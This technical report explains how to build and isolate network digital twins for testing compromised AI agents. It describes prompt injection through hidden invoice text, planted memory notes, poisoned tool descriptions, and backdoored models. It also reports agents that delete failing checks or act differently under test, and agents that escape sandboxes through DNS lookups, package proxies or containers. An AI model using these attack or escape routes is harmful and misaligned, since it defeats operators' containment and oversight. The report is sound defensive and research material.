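# Digital twins of networks containing compromised AI agents: how to isolate them and what their results can show

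## What a network twin is and what a compromised agent is

A network digital twin is a working copy of a specific computer network, including its servers, software, accounts and permissions. The original network, which has the real users, data and services, is called production. Engineers build a twin to try things that would be reckless in production, such as an untested update or a deliberate attack.

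An AI agent is a language model with tools, permissions and a task, which acts over many steps without being told each one. A compromised agent no longer serves its operator's purpose, perhaps because an outsider has hijacked it or because the model has a flaw. An organisation that runs agents on its network can put a compromised one into a twin of that network to see how far the damage goes. How much the organisation learns depends a good deal on which question it is trying to answer.

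### Strict and loose senses of "digital twin"

The idea of a digital twin comes from aerospace. NASA kept replicas of its Apollo spacecraft on Earth to mirror the condition of the equipment during a mission (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, *Network Digital Twin (NDT)*, 2026). The term "digital twin" emerged around 2010 from NASA planning work, according to the National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024).

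The National Academies report defines a digital twin strictly, as a virtual copy that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a real system, takes in data from that system as it changes, can make predictions, and informs decisions. The report treats two-way interaction between the copy and the original as central, and adds a sentence to an older aerospace definition to make that explicit.

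The term "digital twin" is often used more loosely. In *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Voas, Mell and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition. One definition they quote, from an industry body called the Digital Twin Consortium, requires synchronisation "at a specified frequency and fidelity". Their own simplified version requires only a virtual representation of some real-world entity, concept or notion, so a fixed 3D drawing of an aircraft wing qualifies.

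For networks, Zhou and colleagues use a definition somewhere between the two. Their draft, from a research group of the Internet Research Task Force, defines a digital twin as a counterpart that its operators continually update with data on the original's performance, maintenance and health. But it makes an exception for someone who only wants to assess a configuration change, who can run the twin as an isolated simulation platform without live data.

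Tests of hostile agents need a twin that is a working copy of a particular production network. Engineers either keep the copy up to date or freeze it at a stated date. A frozen copy becomes outdated as the production network changes. A current copy needs a synchronisation feed, the channel through which production data update the twin, and this feed keeps the hostile agent's environment connected to the real network.

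### Which way the data flows

Kritzinger and Karner (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, sorted the manufacturing literature into three levels of integration, and much later work has kept their scheme. The levels differ in which data flows are automatic. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) illustrates the lower two with a car. A design drawing of the car is a digital model, because nothing passes automatically between car and drawing. The dashboard display of speed and mileage is a digital shadow, because it follows the car without steering it. At the top level a change to the digital object also changes the car. The network equivalents would look like this:

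| Level | Real system to copy | Copy to real system | Example on a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital model | By hand | By hand | Virtual machines that an engineer sets up from last month's inventory |
| Digital shadow | Automatic | By hand | A copy that takes in production's configuration changes every night |
| Digital twin | Automatic | Automatic | A controller that tries a routing change in the copy, then applies it to the live routers |

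In practice, the word "twin" doesn't reliably indicate a system's level. Kritzinger and Karner found little literature on the highest level. *Toward Reproducibility of Digital Twin Research* (2024) notes that what people present as a digital twin is often a digital shadow, and the review *Digital Twin* (2019) compared the level claimed in a range of publications with the level reached. A buyer therefore has to ask whether a product has a channel back into production.

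A twin that holds a hostile agent must not be able to control the real network. Voas and colleagues explain that controlling a real system through its twin requires links in both directions. An attacker who takes over the twin may therefore obtain the system's raw remote controls, along with a simplified set that is easier to use, and can meanwhile show the human operator a false picture. They assume the attacker must first break in, but in a twin built for agent tests, the testers put the attacker inside from the start.

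*The Power of Digital Twins in Cybersecurity*, a CACM blog post by the IT consultant Alex Williams, describes a twin as a synchronised replica that is "safe to break", and a little later as one in two-way interaction with its original. Both descriptions can hold only if there is some barrier between the twin and the original, since breaking one side of a two-way link may well break the other. However faithful the copy, its safety comes from isolation, meaning the measures that stop anything in the twin from changing production or any third party's system.

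Some engineers have given up the return channel. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) uses a one-way shadow because cybersecurity makes it "highly unlikely" that a twin could control the system, though it keeps the word "twin". A test twin can also do without the return channel and still be useful. According to *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026), a twin's output may return to the real system as control, corrections or recommendations, and the National Academies committee accepts a person as part of the loop. For example, someone might read a test result, decide that an agent holds too many permissions, and remove some by hand. This arrangement could still count as a digital twin under the committee's definition, although it is a shadow in Kritzinger and Karner's scheme.

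Cutting off control still leaves sensitive data exposed. A good copy gathers a great deal of it in one place, and Voas and colleagues warn that whoever compromises the copy has all of it. Williams notes that an attacker can also use a twin as a blueprint. Isolation therefore has to cover egress too, meaning any traffic or data that leaves the twin, whether or not it changes anything on arrival.

### Neighbouring test environments

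Four other kinds of environment are close enough to a twin to cause confusion.

A sandbox confines whatever runs inside it and doesn't have to resemble any real system. A mail gateway uses one when it opens each attachment in a disposable virtual machine, which can be quite different from the office computers. A cyber range is an environment, often modelled on a type of network, where attackers and defenders practise. For example, the US Department of Defense's National Cyber Range Complex sets up environments with a handful to thousands of machines for tests and training.

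A honeypot is a decoy, such as a false payroll server on a firm's office network. No employee has a reason to log in, so any login is a warning. Real intruders must be able to reach a honeypot for it to work, whereas a twin containing a hostile agent must be isolated. A staging environment is used to test software just before release. For example, a firm might run the next version of its web shop there with a test payment account. Staging may be the closest of the four to production, but its builders assume that the software in it is not hostile, and they may leave it connected to shared services such as the company login or the store of software packages. A hostile agent could use those connections.

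The categories overlap because a twin can do some of these jobs. Zhou and colleagues propose using network twins to run cyber-range exercises fitted to the real network and to check updates before release. They also suggest, for future research, using a twin as a sandbox for verifying the actions of autonomous agents. A twin differs from the other tools because it copies one specific network closely enough for a finding in the copy to count as evidence about the original.

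How engineers build a twin affects what its results can show. Emulation runs the real software on substitute machines, while simulation computes or generates the responses that software would have given. Most choices between them depend on fidelity, which is how closely the twin matches production in the respects that matter to a stated question, so the same twin can have high fidelity for one question and low fidelity for another. The National Academies committee similarly asks that a virtual representation be fit for purpose, with its level of detail chosen for the decision at hand.

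### What an agent consists of

An agent on a network has six parts. The model is a trained language model that reads and produces text. The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions. Tools are programs that the model can call by writing a request in a set format, for example to read a file, send a message or restart a server. Memory is the notes and records kept from one task to the next. Credentials are the passwords and keys the agent uses to log in to other systems. The sixth part is the messages it exchanges with other agents, which may assign it work or receive its results.

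These parts run in a loop. The model reads the system prompt, the task and whatever memory the surrounding software supplies, and writes a tool request. The software carries out the request with the agent's credentials and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model reports that the task is finished. In a twin, some tools may be missing or too dangerous to connect. Testers can replace them with a tool simulator, which is a language model that makes up replies like those the real tool would give.

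The loop is vulnerable because the model receives both the operator's instructions and sentences from a stranger's email as text. Training can teach the model to rank the operator's instructions above the email, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees that it will.

### The example firm

An invented firm has 40 servers and 60 agents that all run on the same commercial model. Each agent does 50 tasks a day, for a total of 3,000. Thirty mail agents read incoming post, answer what they can and open tickets for the rest. Fifteen ticket agents trust what the mail agents write, sort the tickets and pass software faults on as work orders. Twelve code agents take those work orders as instructions and change the firm's programs. Three deployment agents, which hold administrator keys to all 40 servers, install the changes that code agents mark as ready. Nobody approves routine changes by hand. Anyone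 in the world who has the address can write to the mail agents, so three hand-offs separate a stranger from the servers.

### Four ways to compromise an agent

The first way into this firm is prompt injection, which means placing text in what an agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. For example, an outsider sends an invoice with a line in white type on a white background, asking the reader to open an urgent ticket to switch off logging on one server. The mail agent reads the line and opens the ticket. The attack doesn't change the agent's model, keys or tools. The injected text may be gone once the task ends, unless the agent has copied it into a ticket, where a ticket agent will read it next.

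An attacker can also alter the agent's memory or tools, and the effect lasts longer. For example, an attacker could plant a false note in a ticket agent's memory that requests from a certain address have prior approval. The agent would then start every later task with that note, even after the message that planted it is gone. Similarly, an update to a code agent's package-search tool could add an instruction to the tool's description to include the firm's configuration file in every search. The agent may then leak that file while doing legitimate work.

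An attacker with stolen credentials can act in an agent's name without tampering with its model. For example, the attacker might copy a deployment agent's key from a log file and use it to send commands to the servers, while the agent may still be working normally. It is hard to distinguish the attacker's commands from the agent's on the servers. A tester can reproduce this case by giving the key to an ordinary script, without needing a misbehaving model.

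The last way an agent can be compromised is through a flaw in the model itself, introduced in training by accident or because someone tampered with the training data. A code agent might have learned that a task counts as finished when all checks pass, and so delete a check that keeps failing. Or the model might behave well until a particular phrase or date appears. Clearing the memory and replacing the keys would not remove the flaw, and all 60 agents have it because they run on the same model.

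### What people ask of a twin

The firm's managers might use a twin to study five questions: what a compromised agent could reach, whether the compromise would spread to other agents, whether anyone would notice, whether the response would work, and what the agent will do next. A twin can provide much better answers to some of these questions than to others.

An agent's reach, meaning the systems and data it can access, is the easiest thing to model because it depends on accounts, permissions and network routes, which engineers can largely copy from configuration files. If a mail agent's key opens the payroll database in an accurate copy, it also opens the one in production, whatever the agent's motives.

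Spread depends on the same configuration and on how each receiving model responds to a hostile message. A ticket agent might ignore such a message nine times and follow it the tenth, so a single run is weak evidence and testers have to count outcomes over many runs.

It is even harder to tell from a twin whether anyone would notice the compromise. A twin can copy the alarm rules well, but it reproduces poorly the ordinary traffic that an alarm has to stand out from. At the example firm, one odd ticket would arrive among the 750 tasks that the ticket agents handle each day. The twin may also leave out the people who read the alarms. As for the response, revoking a key or restoring a server can work in a good copy just as it does in production, but a drill in the twin gives much weaker evidence about whether the right person would answer the phone at three in the morning.

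A network twin is least suited to predicting what the compromised agent will do next. NASA's early definition of a digital twin relied on the best available physical models of a vehicle. An engine's twin can forecast wear because it models the physics that governs the real metal, and metal does not behave differently when it is being tested. No comparable equations predict what a language model will write in reply to text that nobody has written yet. A model may also show evaluation awareness, meaning that it can tell, or says it believes, that it is being tested, and it may act differently as a result. The danger is then a false clearance, in which the agent passes a test for some property in simulation but fails on the same property in the real deployment.

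## Building the copy and checking it against the real network

Engineers who build a twin should start by writing down one question that is precise enough for a test to answer. A test can establish whether somebody who controls a mail agent at the example firm could get a command to run on the payroll server, given the permissions on 1 October, but not whether the firm's agents are safe in general. To answer the payroll question, the engineers need an exact copy of the accounts, the keys and the hand-offs between agents. They can leave out realistic office traffic, which they would need if they were asking whether anyone would notice the intrusion.

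### What to copy

A copy used to study routing may need only the topology, meaning the machines, the links and the firewalls between them. To study agents, it usually also has to include the hosts, the services that run on them, the permissions, the agents themselves, the people who work with them and the outside services they call. An ordinary inventory leaves out details of all of these, and some of the missing details can reverse a result.

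If an engineer copies a host's software version but not its build settings, an attack can succeed on the copy and fail on the real host, or the reverse. In *HAVE*, Sammartino and Pasquini (2026) attacked the same small programs compiled with different levels of protection. One attack used a stack overflow, in which overlong input overwrites part of a program's working memory. It succeeded in all 100 attempts on an unprotected build, 20 of 100 on a partly protected build, and none of 100 on a fully protected one. They also tested a published exploit for sudo, a standard Linux program for running commands as administrator. It worked in all 50 attempts with the protections off and failed in all 100 with the default settings of Ubuntu, a common version of Linux. Build settings made no difference for another kind of flaw, where a program passes a stranger's text straight to the operating system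 as a command. That attack succeeded every time at every level of protection.

Errors of this kind compound along a path through the network. Sammartino and Pasquini built a five-machine example and estimated the chance that each step would succeed from published severity scores, which gave the attacker a 40% chance of reaching the last machine. With measured success rates, that chance rose to 89%.

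For each agent, the engineers have to record the exact model version and the settings that control how much the model's output varies. The product name doesn't identify the version, because a provider may update the model without changing the name. The engineers also have to copy the system prompt and every tool description word for word, because the model reads both. They have to copy the agent's memory too, and record when they copied it. If a ticket agent in production holds a planted note about "prior approval", a copy that starts with an empty memory will behave like a healthy agent.

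The example firm rents its model from a commercial provider, so it can't copy the model into the twin. The twin can either call the provider over the internet, which opens a route out of the twin, or run a different model, whose behaviour is weak evidence about the firm's own agents.

The firm can't copy its staff or its suppliers' computers either. For these the engineers need substitutes.

### Choosing between emulation, simulation and a tool simulator

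Emulation costs the most and usually loses the least, because the real software runs and enforces its own rules. Simulation is cheaper and faster, but it contains only the behaviour that somebody thought to write into it. A tool simulator can answer requests nobody foresaw, though its answers are invented. A reasonable allocation for the example firm might look like this:

| Part | Method | Main cost | What the copy loses |
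|---|---|---|---|
| Topology and links | Emulation with virtual switches | Memory and set-up time | Quirks of physical equipment |
| Hosts and services | Emulation with the same software builds | Memory, licences, work on hidden settings | Real hardware timing |
| Permissions | Emulation with the real identity software, production's rules and new keys | A careful export | Rules that someone set by hand outside the export |
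| Agents | The same model version, prompts, tools and memory | Fees for model calls | Later changes by the provider |
| Human users | Simulation by scripts | Low | Judgement, mistakes, sudden bursts of work |
| Outside services with predictable requests | Simulation with recorded or computed replies | Moderate | Replies to requests nobody recorded |
| Outside services with open-ended requests | Tool simulator | A model call for every request | Consistency and enforced rules |

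Research platforms often rely on simulation alone. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, compared 17 platforms for developing automated network defences, including his own. Eight of them only simulate a network, four only emulate one, and five do both.

A small network can be emulated inexpensively. Barletta, Caivano and colleagues (2026), in *A Digital Twin to Improve Cyber-Social Impact*, built a scripted twin of an industrial control system on a modest workstation with 16 GB of memory. They emulated the hosts, switches and links with Mininet, simulated the physical process and its controllers with an extension called MiniCPS, and prompted a language model to generate the data that flows through the system. Generating the data keeps the cost down, but an alarm that works on invented data may not work on data from a real plant.

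Tool simulators grew out of an old software-testing practice, replacing a real service with a stub, which is a small program that returns fixed answers. Programmers testing a web shop's checkout, for example, use a stub in place of the payment service to avoid charging real cards. Stubs work when the tester knows in advance what requests the software will make, but an agent may make almost any request. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead used the language model GPT-4 to simulate the tools. Testers could then try an agent on a tool that nobody had built, as long as they could describe it. The paper's title calls this emulation, but this report calls it simulation because no real tool runs.

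When the agent writes a tool request, the surrounding software intercepts it and sends it to a second model, along with the tool's description and a record of earlier requests and replies. The second model writes a reply in the tool's format, and the software passes it to the agent as if the tool had answered.

The second model has only the record of earlier exchanges to keep the imaginary system consistent. If the agent deletes a file at step 3, the model's reply at step 30 may not reflect the deletion. Engineers can reduce this problem by keeping files and accounts in a real database and using the model only to word the replies. A tool simulator doesn't enforce permissions, so it can't show whether a mail agent's key opens the payroll database. It is better suited to something like a supplier's booking system, where the agent needs a plausible answer and the details hardly matter. Simulation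 also gets more expensive with use, because every tool request needs an extra model call. If each of the firm's 3,000 daily tasks involves ten tool requests, simulating every tool for one day takes 30,000 extra calls. OpenAI has measured how realistic such replies are, and those results are discussed with the other comparisons of simulated and real runs.

### A twin of 64 servers on one machine

In *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025) used an emulated network of 64 servers to study when a defender should take servers offline for recovery during a long intrusion. The twin ran on one physical server with 24 processor cores and 768 GB of memory, an average of 12 GB per emulated server. The example firm's 40 servers might fit on a similar machine, provided none is a large database.

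Each emulated server is a container, which packages a program with its libraries and settings and shares the core of the host's operating system. The containers run web servers, deliberately vulnerable programs and Snort, a widely used program that alerts on suspicious traffic. A Linux feature called cgroups caps the processor time and memory each container can use. Without these caps, one busy container could slow down the other 63, which would not happen between separate machines.

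The builders used network namespaces to give the containers a network. A namespace is a separate logical copy of the operating system's networking functions, with its own addresses and routing table. Virtual cables and switches connect the namespaces in the same layout as the target network. If a twin is too large for one machine, the platform can spread it over several and tunnel the traffic between them, as Hammar explains in his thesis.

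Links inside one machine are far faster and more reliable than real ones, so the platform uses traffic shaping to imitate real links. A Linux module called NetEm limits the data rate and adds delay, variation in delay and packet loss. Hammar gave the links between servers a capacity of 1 gigabit per second with no losses. Links to outside clients got 100 megabits per second and lost 0.1% of packets, with random bursts of 1% loss. He took these figures from published work on enterprise and wide-area networks, the newest from 2002. They are reasonable defaults for research on defence methods, but an engineer who copies a particular network should measure that network's links.

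The clients are programs as well. They arrive according to a Poisson process, the standard model for events that happen independently at a known average rate. If the average is $\lambda$ arrivals per minute, the probability of exactly $k$ arrivals in $t$ minutes is

$$P(k) = \frac{(\lambda t)^k e^{-\lambda t}}{k!}$$

Each client stays for a random length of time and moves from one service to the next according to fixed probabilities.

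The example firm could generate its incoming mail in the same way. Its 30 mail agents do 1,500 tasks a day, so if each task is one message, $\lambda$ is about 1.04 per minute. The probability of five minutes without any mail would then be about 0.5%, but in a real office that happens every night. A constant rate would therefore be a poor basis for testing whether the night shift notices an unusual message. Hammar and colleagues let the rate follow a trend and a repeating cycle in one of their scenarios, which brings the model closer to daily and weekly rhythms. The arrivals are still independent of each other, whereas in a real office one mistaken invoice run may bring in 200 complaints within the hour.

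Hammar sends the commands that restart services or change settings over a separate management network so that they don't interfere with the traffic under study. On a shared network, these commands could trigger alerts or slow the servers. Each emulated device also runs a monitoring program that regularly reports its measurements, with thousands per time step across the twin.

Emulation runs in real time, which may be too slow for training an automated defender, so the platform uses emulation to build a simulation. Hammar and colleagues measured Snort's alerts, weighted by priority, about 100,000 times on the twin and used the measurements to estimate how alerts are distributed during an intrusion. They used this distribution in four simulated scenarios and ran a fifth scenario on the twin itself.

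As the number of measurements grows, the estimated distribution converges on the twin's true distribution. If the twin's clients behave differently from those on the production network, more measurements will make the estimate more precise for the twin but won't correct that difference.

The platform's overall results call for similar caution. *CSLE* (2026), a later paper on the same platform, reports that the method narrowed the gap between simulated and practical performance in four security use cases. In Hammar's thesis, a strategy's operational performance means its performance in the emulation. If practical performance means the same in the later paper, the result supports using emulation to check simulation, but does not show how closely either matches a production network.

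### Twins for incident response

Two studies from 2026 used twins to work out what had happened in an attack and to test repairs. Gao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*, adapted the platform just described into a containerised network of about 33 components in several subnets. Some of its machines connect to more than one subnet, so an attacker can use them to move between subnets.

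A language model first reads the alerts and logs and infers which attack steps took place on which machines. The twin then replays those steps. If the inference is right, the replay should produce the same effects as the incident, so the software compares the two on the affected hosts, the state of services and privileges, signs of backdoors, the alerts, and the paths open to the attacker. It returns any differences to the model, which revises its inference once.

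Across three attack scenarios, this revision raised the accuracy for six of 14 attack steps and lowered it for none. The biggest gain was from 15% to 65%, for an exploit that gives an ordinary user administrator rights. Three of the six gains were only five percentage points, or one prediction out of 20.

Next, the system proposes repairs and tests them. It confirms that the files, services and network paths named in a command exist, runs the command in the twin, and checks whether the affected machine has reached the intended stage of recovery. Every test starts from the same saved state, so a failed repair can't affect the next test. The system recovered the network in 86% to 90% of trials, compared with 60% to 72% for the best of three general-purpose models in each scenario. Planning took 80 to 107 minutes on average, longer than with any of those models. Running real software for each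 candidate repair and then restoring the saved state adds to this time.

A trial counts as a success only if the repair passes validation in the twin, where the system had already tested its commands. The result is therefore good evidence that testing commands filters out those that don't work, but much weaker evidence that the remaining commands would work on a separate production network.

In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, Gao, Li and Hammar (2026) used a smaller twin with five servers. A simulated attack graph, which maps the possible steps from machine to machine, helps decide which machine to repair first. The graph's probabilities come from repeated attack attempts in the emulated network, which is also used to test the repair commands. The researchers suggest building such a twin from snapshots of a cloud system, which would also capture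 settings that aren't listed in any inventory. They acknowledge that a wrong guess about the attack leads to a wrong graph, and that every failed check requires another round of generating commands and resetting the twin.

When a firm uses replay in a real incident and the two disagree, either the model has guessed the wrong attack or the engineers have built the copy incorrectly. Gao and colleagues attribute every discrepancy to the guess, which is reasonable when the experiments run entirely on their own testbed. A firm can do the same only after it has checked its copy against the real network.

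### Checking the copy

Fidelity depends on the question the twin is meant to answer, so a single score for the whole twin is of little use. Different kinds of checks catch different faults.

The easiest check is to compare configurations. A script exports the settings of the real network and the twin, ignores those that ought to differ, such as keys, and lists the remaining differences. This finds a missing account or an outdated program, but it misses differences in settings that the export doesn't cover.

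Replaying recorded requests tests whether the twin's services respond as production's do. The engineers record requests to production along with the answers. They restore the twin to the state production was in when the recording began, send it the same requests in the same order, and count how many answers match. They have to decide beforehand which answers count as matching. A different timestamp is harmless, but "access denied" in place of a file is a mismatch.

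Recorded requests come from normal work and nearly all of them succeed, so they barely test whether the copy refuses the same requests as production. A compromised agent will try things that no healthy agent has tried. The engineers should therefore add requests that production ought to refuse, such as an attempt by a mail agent's account to read a harmless test file on the payroll server, and compare how production and the copy respond.

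The comparison can also cover whole tasks. A trace is the ordered record of everything that happened in one task. For example, a message arrives, a mail agent opens a ticket, and a ticket agent writes a work order. The engineer lines up a trace from production with one from the twin and looks for the first step where they differ, because later differences may follow from that one.

Traces are harder to compare when agents are involved, because a language model may act differently on the same input. The engineer first needs to know how much variation is normal. If two runs of the same 100 tasks in the same twin diverge on 15 tasks, a divergence on 16 between the twin and production is not evidence that the copy is bad. The engineer can also test the copied services separately, by sending them an agent's recorded tool requests without running the model, and test the model's choices afterwards.

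All these results go out of date. Drift is the difference that builds up between production and the twin after the twin is updated, and it can grow quickly where agents change the software. The example firm's three deployment agents do a total of 150 tasks a day. If each task installs one change, a twin last updated a week ago lacks 1,050 changes.

To measure drift, the engineers repeat the configuration comparison and the replay at fixed intervals and record the mismatches against the number of days since the last update. If differences in permissions exceed the agreed limit after four days, a twin copied on Monday is out of date for questions about permissions by Friday, even if its topology is still correct. A provider can change a hosted model without any change appearing in the configuration files, so the engineers should also give the agents the same set of tasks each time and check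 whether the results change. More frequent updates reduce drift, but they require keeping a synchronisation feed open to production.

### Predictions tested on physical equipment

A harder test is to use the twin to predict the effect of a change, then make that change on real equipment. The test laboratory EANTC did this in 2026 as part of an interoperability test, which checks whether equipment from different manufacturers works together. It published the results as *Digital Twin*, which is also the title of the 2019 review.

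The twin imported the nodes, links and routing settings of a physical test network with devices from several manufacturers, including Arista, Cisco, HPE and ZTE. In the twin, the testers added nodes and links, made a link fail, and changed a link's cost, the number routers use to choose between paths. When they repeated each change on the physical network, the routing matched the twin's prediction.

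The evidence is thin, since EANTC lists one combination of equipment for each change and gives no figures for how closely the routes agreed. The result is still plausible because routers calculate paths from link costs by fixed rules, so a copy with the same costs and rules should find the same paths. The match supports using a twin to study which machines an agent can reach, but not how the agent will behave.

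EANTC also built the topology in two independent runs with different control software, and the node and link counts matched. This is a useful first check but a weak one, because two networks with the same counts can be wired quite differently.

Sammartino and Pasquini measured how long successful attacks took on virtual machines, and they advise using the times only to rank attack paths. An attack that took 3 milliseconds will probably still be quicker on other hardware than one that took 71, but the times can't be converted into the response times of a physical controller, such as the small computers that run factory machinery. They offer no measurements from physical controllers to support this advice. The ranking may be unreliable when two times are close.

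Suppose that in the example firm's twin, a hijacked deployment agent needs 40 seconds to reach all the servers, and an engineer needs 60 seconds to revoke its key. The result suggests that the agent might also finish first in production, but the firm can't conclude that it would do so by 20 seconds, because the margin could be quite different with production's hardware and load.

### Is a full copy worth building?

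The 2022 ipSpace.net blog post *Network Digital Twins Work Best in PowerPoint* replies to someone who wanted to clone parts of a production network to test changes automatically. It suggests that this might be solving the wrong problem. Virtual devices don't reproduce every quirk in how physical ones forward traffic, and even their network interfaces have different names.

His main objection concerns inconsistent configurations. If every device follows a clean design, a small lab that covers each role is enough, without a twin of the whole network. But most networks have grown haphazardly over years or decades. A partial copy of such a network is representative only if it contains every odd configuration, which may mean copying everything. He would rather engineers standardise the network first and then build a small lab. He also asks whether they have written any tests to run in it.

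He concedes that virtual labs have value and that almost any testing before a change is much better than hoping for the best. His advice seems right for the routine changes he has in mind. Standardising would also help against compromised agents, because it removes forgotten accounts and unnecessary exceptions.

It is less convincing as advice for tests with a hostile agent. Such tests are meant to find the oddities that a tidy lab leaves out, such as an old administrator account left on one server out of 40. A lab built from the design would show what the agent could reach if everyone had followed the design. A sensible compromise is to copy the whole network's permissions, which mostly means exporting data, and to fully emulate only the hosts on a path relevant to the question. The author is right that the engineers still need to write the question down first.

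### A worked example with 400 requests

Suppose the example firm replays 400 recorded requests in its twin and 388 of the answers match, a rate of 97%. When the engineers sort the requests by service, they find that all 12 mismatches are among the 30 requests to the identity service, which decides who may log in and what each account may do. The match rate for that service is only 60%.

| Requests to | Number | Matches | Mismatches | Mismatch rate |
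|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity service | 30 | 18 | 12 | 40% |
| All other services | 370 | 370 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 400 | 388 | 12 | 3% |

This twin is unfit for any question about permissions. An attack path may depend on several permission decisions, and one wrong answer can open or close the whole path. If the twin has an independent 60% chance of getting each of three decisions right, it gets all three right only 22% of the time. Someone who relied on the overall figure of 97% would have expected 91%. If the twin refuses access that production grants, the managers will also underestimate what a hijacked agent can do.

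Thirty requests are also a small sample. The Wilson interval, which Sammartino and Pasquini use for their attack attempts, gives a range of plausible values for a rate estimated from a sample. If the 30 requests are a random sample, the 95% interval for the identity service's mismatch rate is about 25% to 58%. The other services had no mismatches in 370 requests, so the interval for their rate is zero to about 1%. The twin may therefore still be useful for questions that don't involve the identity service, such as whether a restored mail server can read its old queue.

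The engineers might find that they had exported the accounts but not the groups the accounts belong to. After correcting this, they could replay the same 30 requests and get 30 matches, but the interval would still allow a mismatch rate of up to 11%. To lower the identity service's upper limit to 1%, they would need about 380 requests with no mismatches, and some of those requests should be ones that production refuses.

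## Keeping the twin from affecting production

In an accurate twin, a hijacked agent can try almost anything it could try in production, so engineers have to make sure that none of it reaches the real network. *How we contain Claude across products*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, splits the risk of running an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. An operator can normally reduce both. But testers who put a compromised agent in a twin have deliberately made misbehaviour likely, so safety depends almost entirely on limiting what the agent can reach.

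The engineers should start by listing every path from the twin to production or to anyone else's systems. A path is anything through which an event in the twin can cause a change outside it, such as a network link or a test report that someone acts on. For each path, they should write down a requirement, the mechanism that enforces it, and a test that would fail if the mechanism were missing. The test matters because a policy that an agent is expected to follow is different from a control that prevents it from acting, as SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override* points out.

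### The example firm's inventory

Suppose the example firm runs its twin on a machine bought for the purpose. Its inventory might look like this:

| Path | Requirement | Mechanism | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network routes | Nothing in the twin can open a connection to the outside | No link from the twin's switches to the office network, and a host firewall that blocks all outbound traffic by default | Try to connect from each of the 40 servers to a listening machine outside, whose log must stay empty |
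| Name lookup | No query leaves the twin | A name server in the twin that answers from a fixed list and forwards nothing | Look up a new name in a domain the firm owns, and check that the domain's name server receives no query |
| Software packages | The 12 code agents can install packages without internet access | A read-only copy of the package store from a stated date | Request a package that isn't in the copy, and check that the request fails |
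| Credentials and identity service | No key from the twin works in production | A separate identity service that issues new keys | Try every twin key against production from a separate machine |
| Shared hosts | An agent that escapes its container finds nothing that production uses | Containers inside virtual machines, on hardware with no other job | Give a tester full control of one container and see whether they can read a marked file on the host |
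| Management network | Engineers can connect in, but the twin can't connect out | A firewall that accepts only connections opened from the management side | Try to connect from each server to the engineers' workstation |
| Model API | Only requests for the model's output leave | A proxy outside the twin that adds the key and refuses everything else | Send a harmless file upload, then a request with a different key |
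| Synchronisation feed | Data only flow inwards | A nightly export over a one-way link | Try to send a file back |
| Other test runs | No run can leave anything for another | New disks, keys and caches for every run | Leave a marked file wherever one run can write, and search for it in the next |
| Results | No person or program carries out text from the twin unchecked | A results store that production's agents can't read | Put a harmless instruction in a result and check that no ticket appears |

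### Network routes, names and packages

Blocking all traffic by default is safer than blocking known dangers, because the engineers only have to list what the twin needs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists network egress controls as mandatory for coding agents. Engineers can still easily leave a path open because it doesn't look like a connection.

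An agent that can look up any domain name can exchange data with an outside server, even if a firewall blocks everything else. To find the address behind a name, a computer sends a query to its local name server, which passes the query on until it reaches a server run by the domain's owner. The agent can therefore send data to the owner in the name and receive data in the reply. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that used name lookup to reach a chatbot outside its test environment.

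An agent with read-only web access can still send data out of the twin, because it chooses the address in every request and the receiving site may store that address. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that agents with permission only to read the web found a way to write to a German wiki.

A package proxy can give compromised agents a way out of the twin, because it is connected to the internet and fetches software at their request. In the OpenAI case that Green describes, such a proxy was the agents' only permitted route out, and they escaped through previously unknown flaws in it. A read-only copy of the packages removes the connection, but engineers then have to add any missing package by hand and repeat the run. This will be inconvenient when code agents request new packages every day.

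The twin's names also matter if the isolation fails. If the twin's payroll server has the same name and address as the real one, a single wrong route could send the agent's commands to production. Invented names should use endings such as .test or .invalid, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. An invented company name with an ordinary ending may belong to someone, as happened in one of Anthropic's tests. But changing names lowers fidelity, because the names also appear in certificates, configuration files and the agents' memory. If the engineers have to keep the real names, the twin needs a stronger barrier around it.

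### Credentials, hosts and the management network

The twin needs production's accounts, groups and rules, but not its keys. The twin's identity service should sign its logins with a key that production has never trusted. If the engineers copy the whole identity database, they may also copy scrambled staff passwords, which an agent could try to guess offline, so they should set new passwords during the export.

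But removing a secret can spoil the test. Suppose a log file in production contains a deployment agent's key, and a hijacked code agent could find it there. If the engineers delete the key from the copied log, that attack can't happen in the twin. They should instead replace it with a new key that has the same rights, but only in the twin. To do this for every secret, they first have to find them all. If the firm's files contain 500 secrets and a scanner finds 98% of them, ten working production secrets remain in the twin, and testing the new keys against production will not reveal them. The network barrier therefore has to block access to production even if an agent in the twin has a working production key.

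Containers are a weak outer barrier because they share the core of the host's operating system, called the kernel, and a flaw in it may give an agent control of the whole host. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* describes tests in which agents escaped from badly configured containers. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and NVIDIA recommends using one to separate the sandbox from the host. However, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a finding that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent skilled at hacking. The example firm should therefore assume that an agent may reach the host, and keep production's programs, disks and keys off that machine. Separate hardware also prevents a runaway test from slowing production by using up shared memory or storage.

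The management network is a particular risk because it connects to every machine in the twin. Even if only the engineers can open connections, the machines still send data back over them. A hostile agent could write a log entry designed to exploit the program that displays it. The management workstation should therefore hold no production keys, and the engineers should wipe it as they do the rest of the test equipment.

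### The model's API

Because the example firm rents its model, the twin has to stay connected to the model's provider. The access key for this paid service should stay outside the twin so the agent can't steal it.

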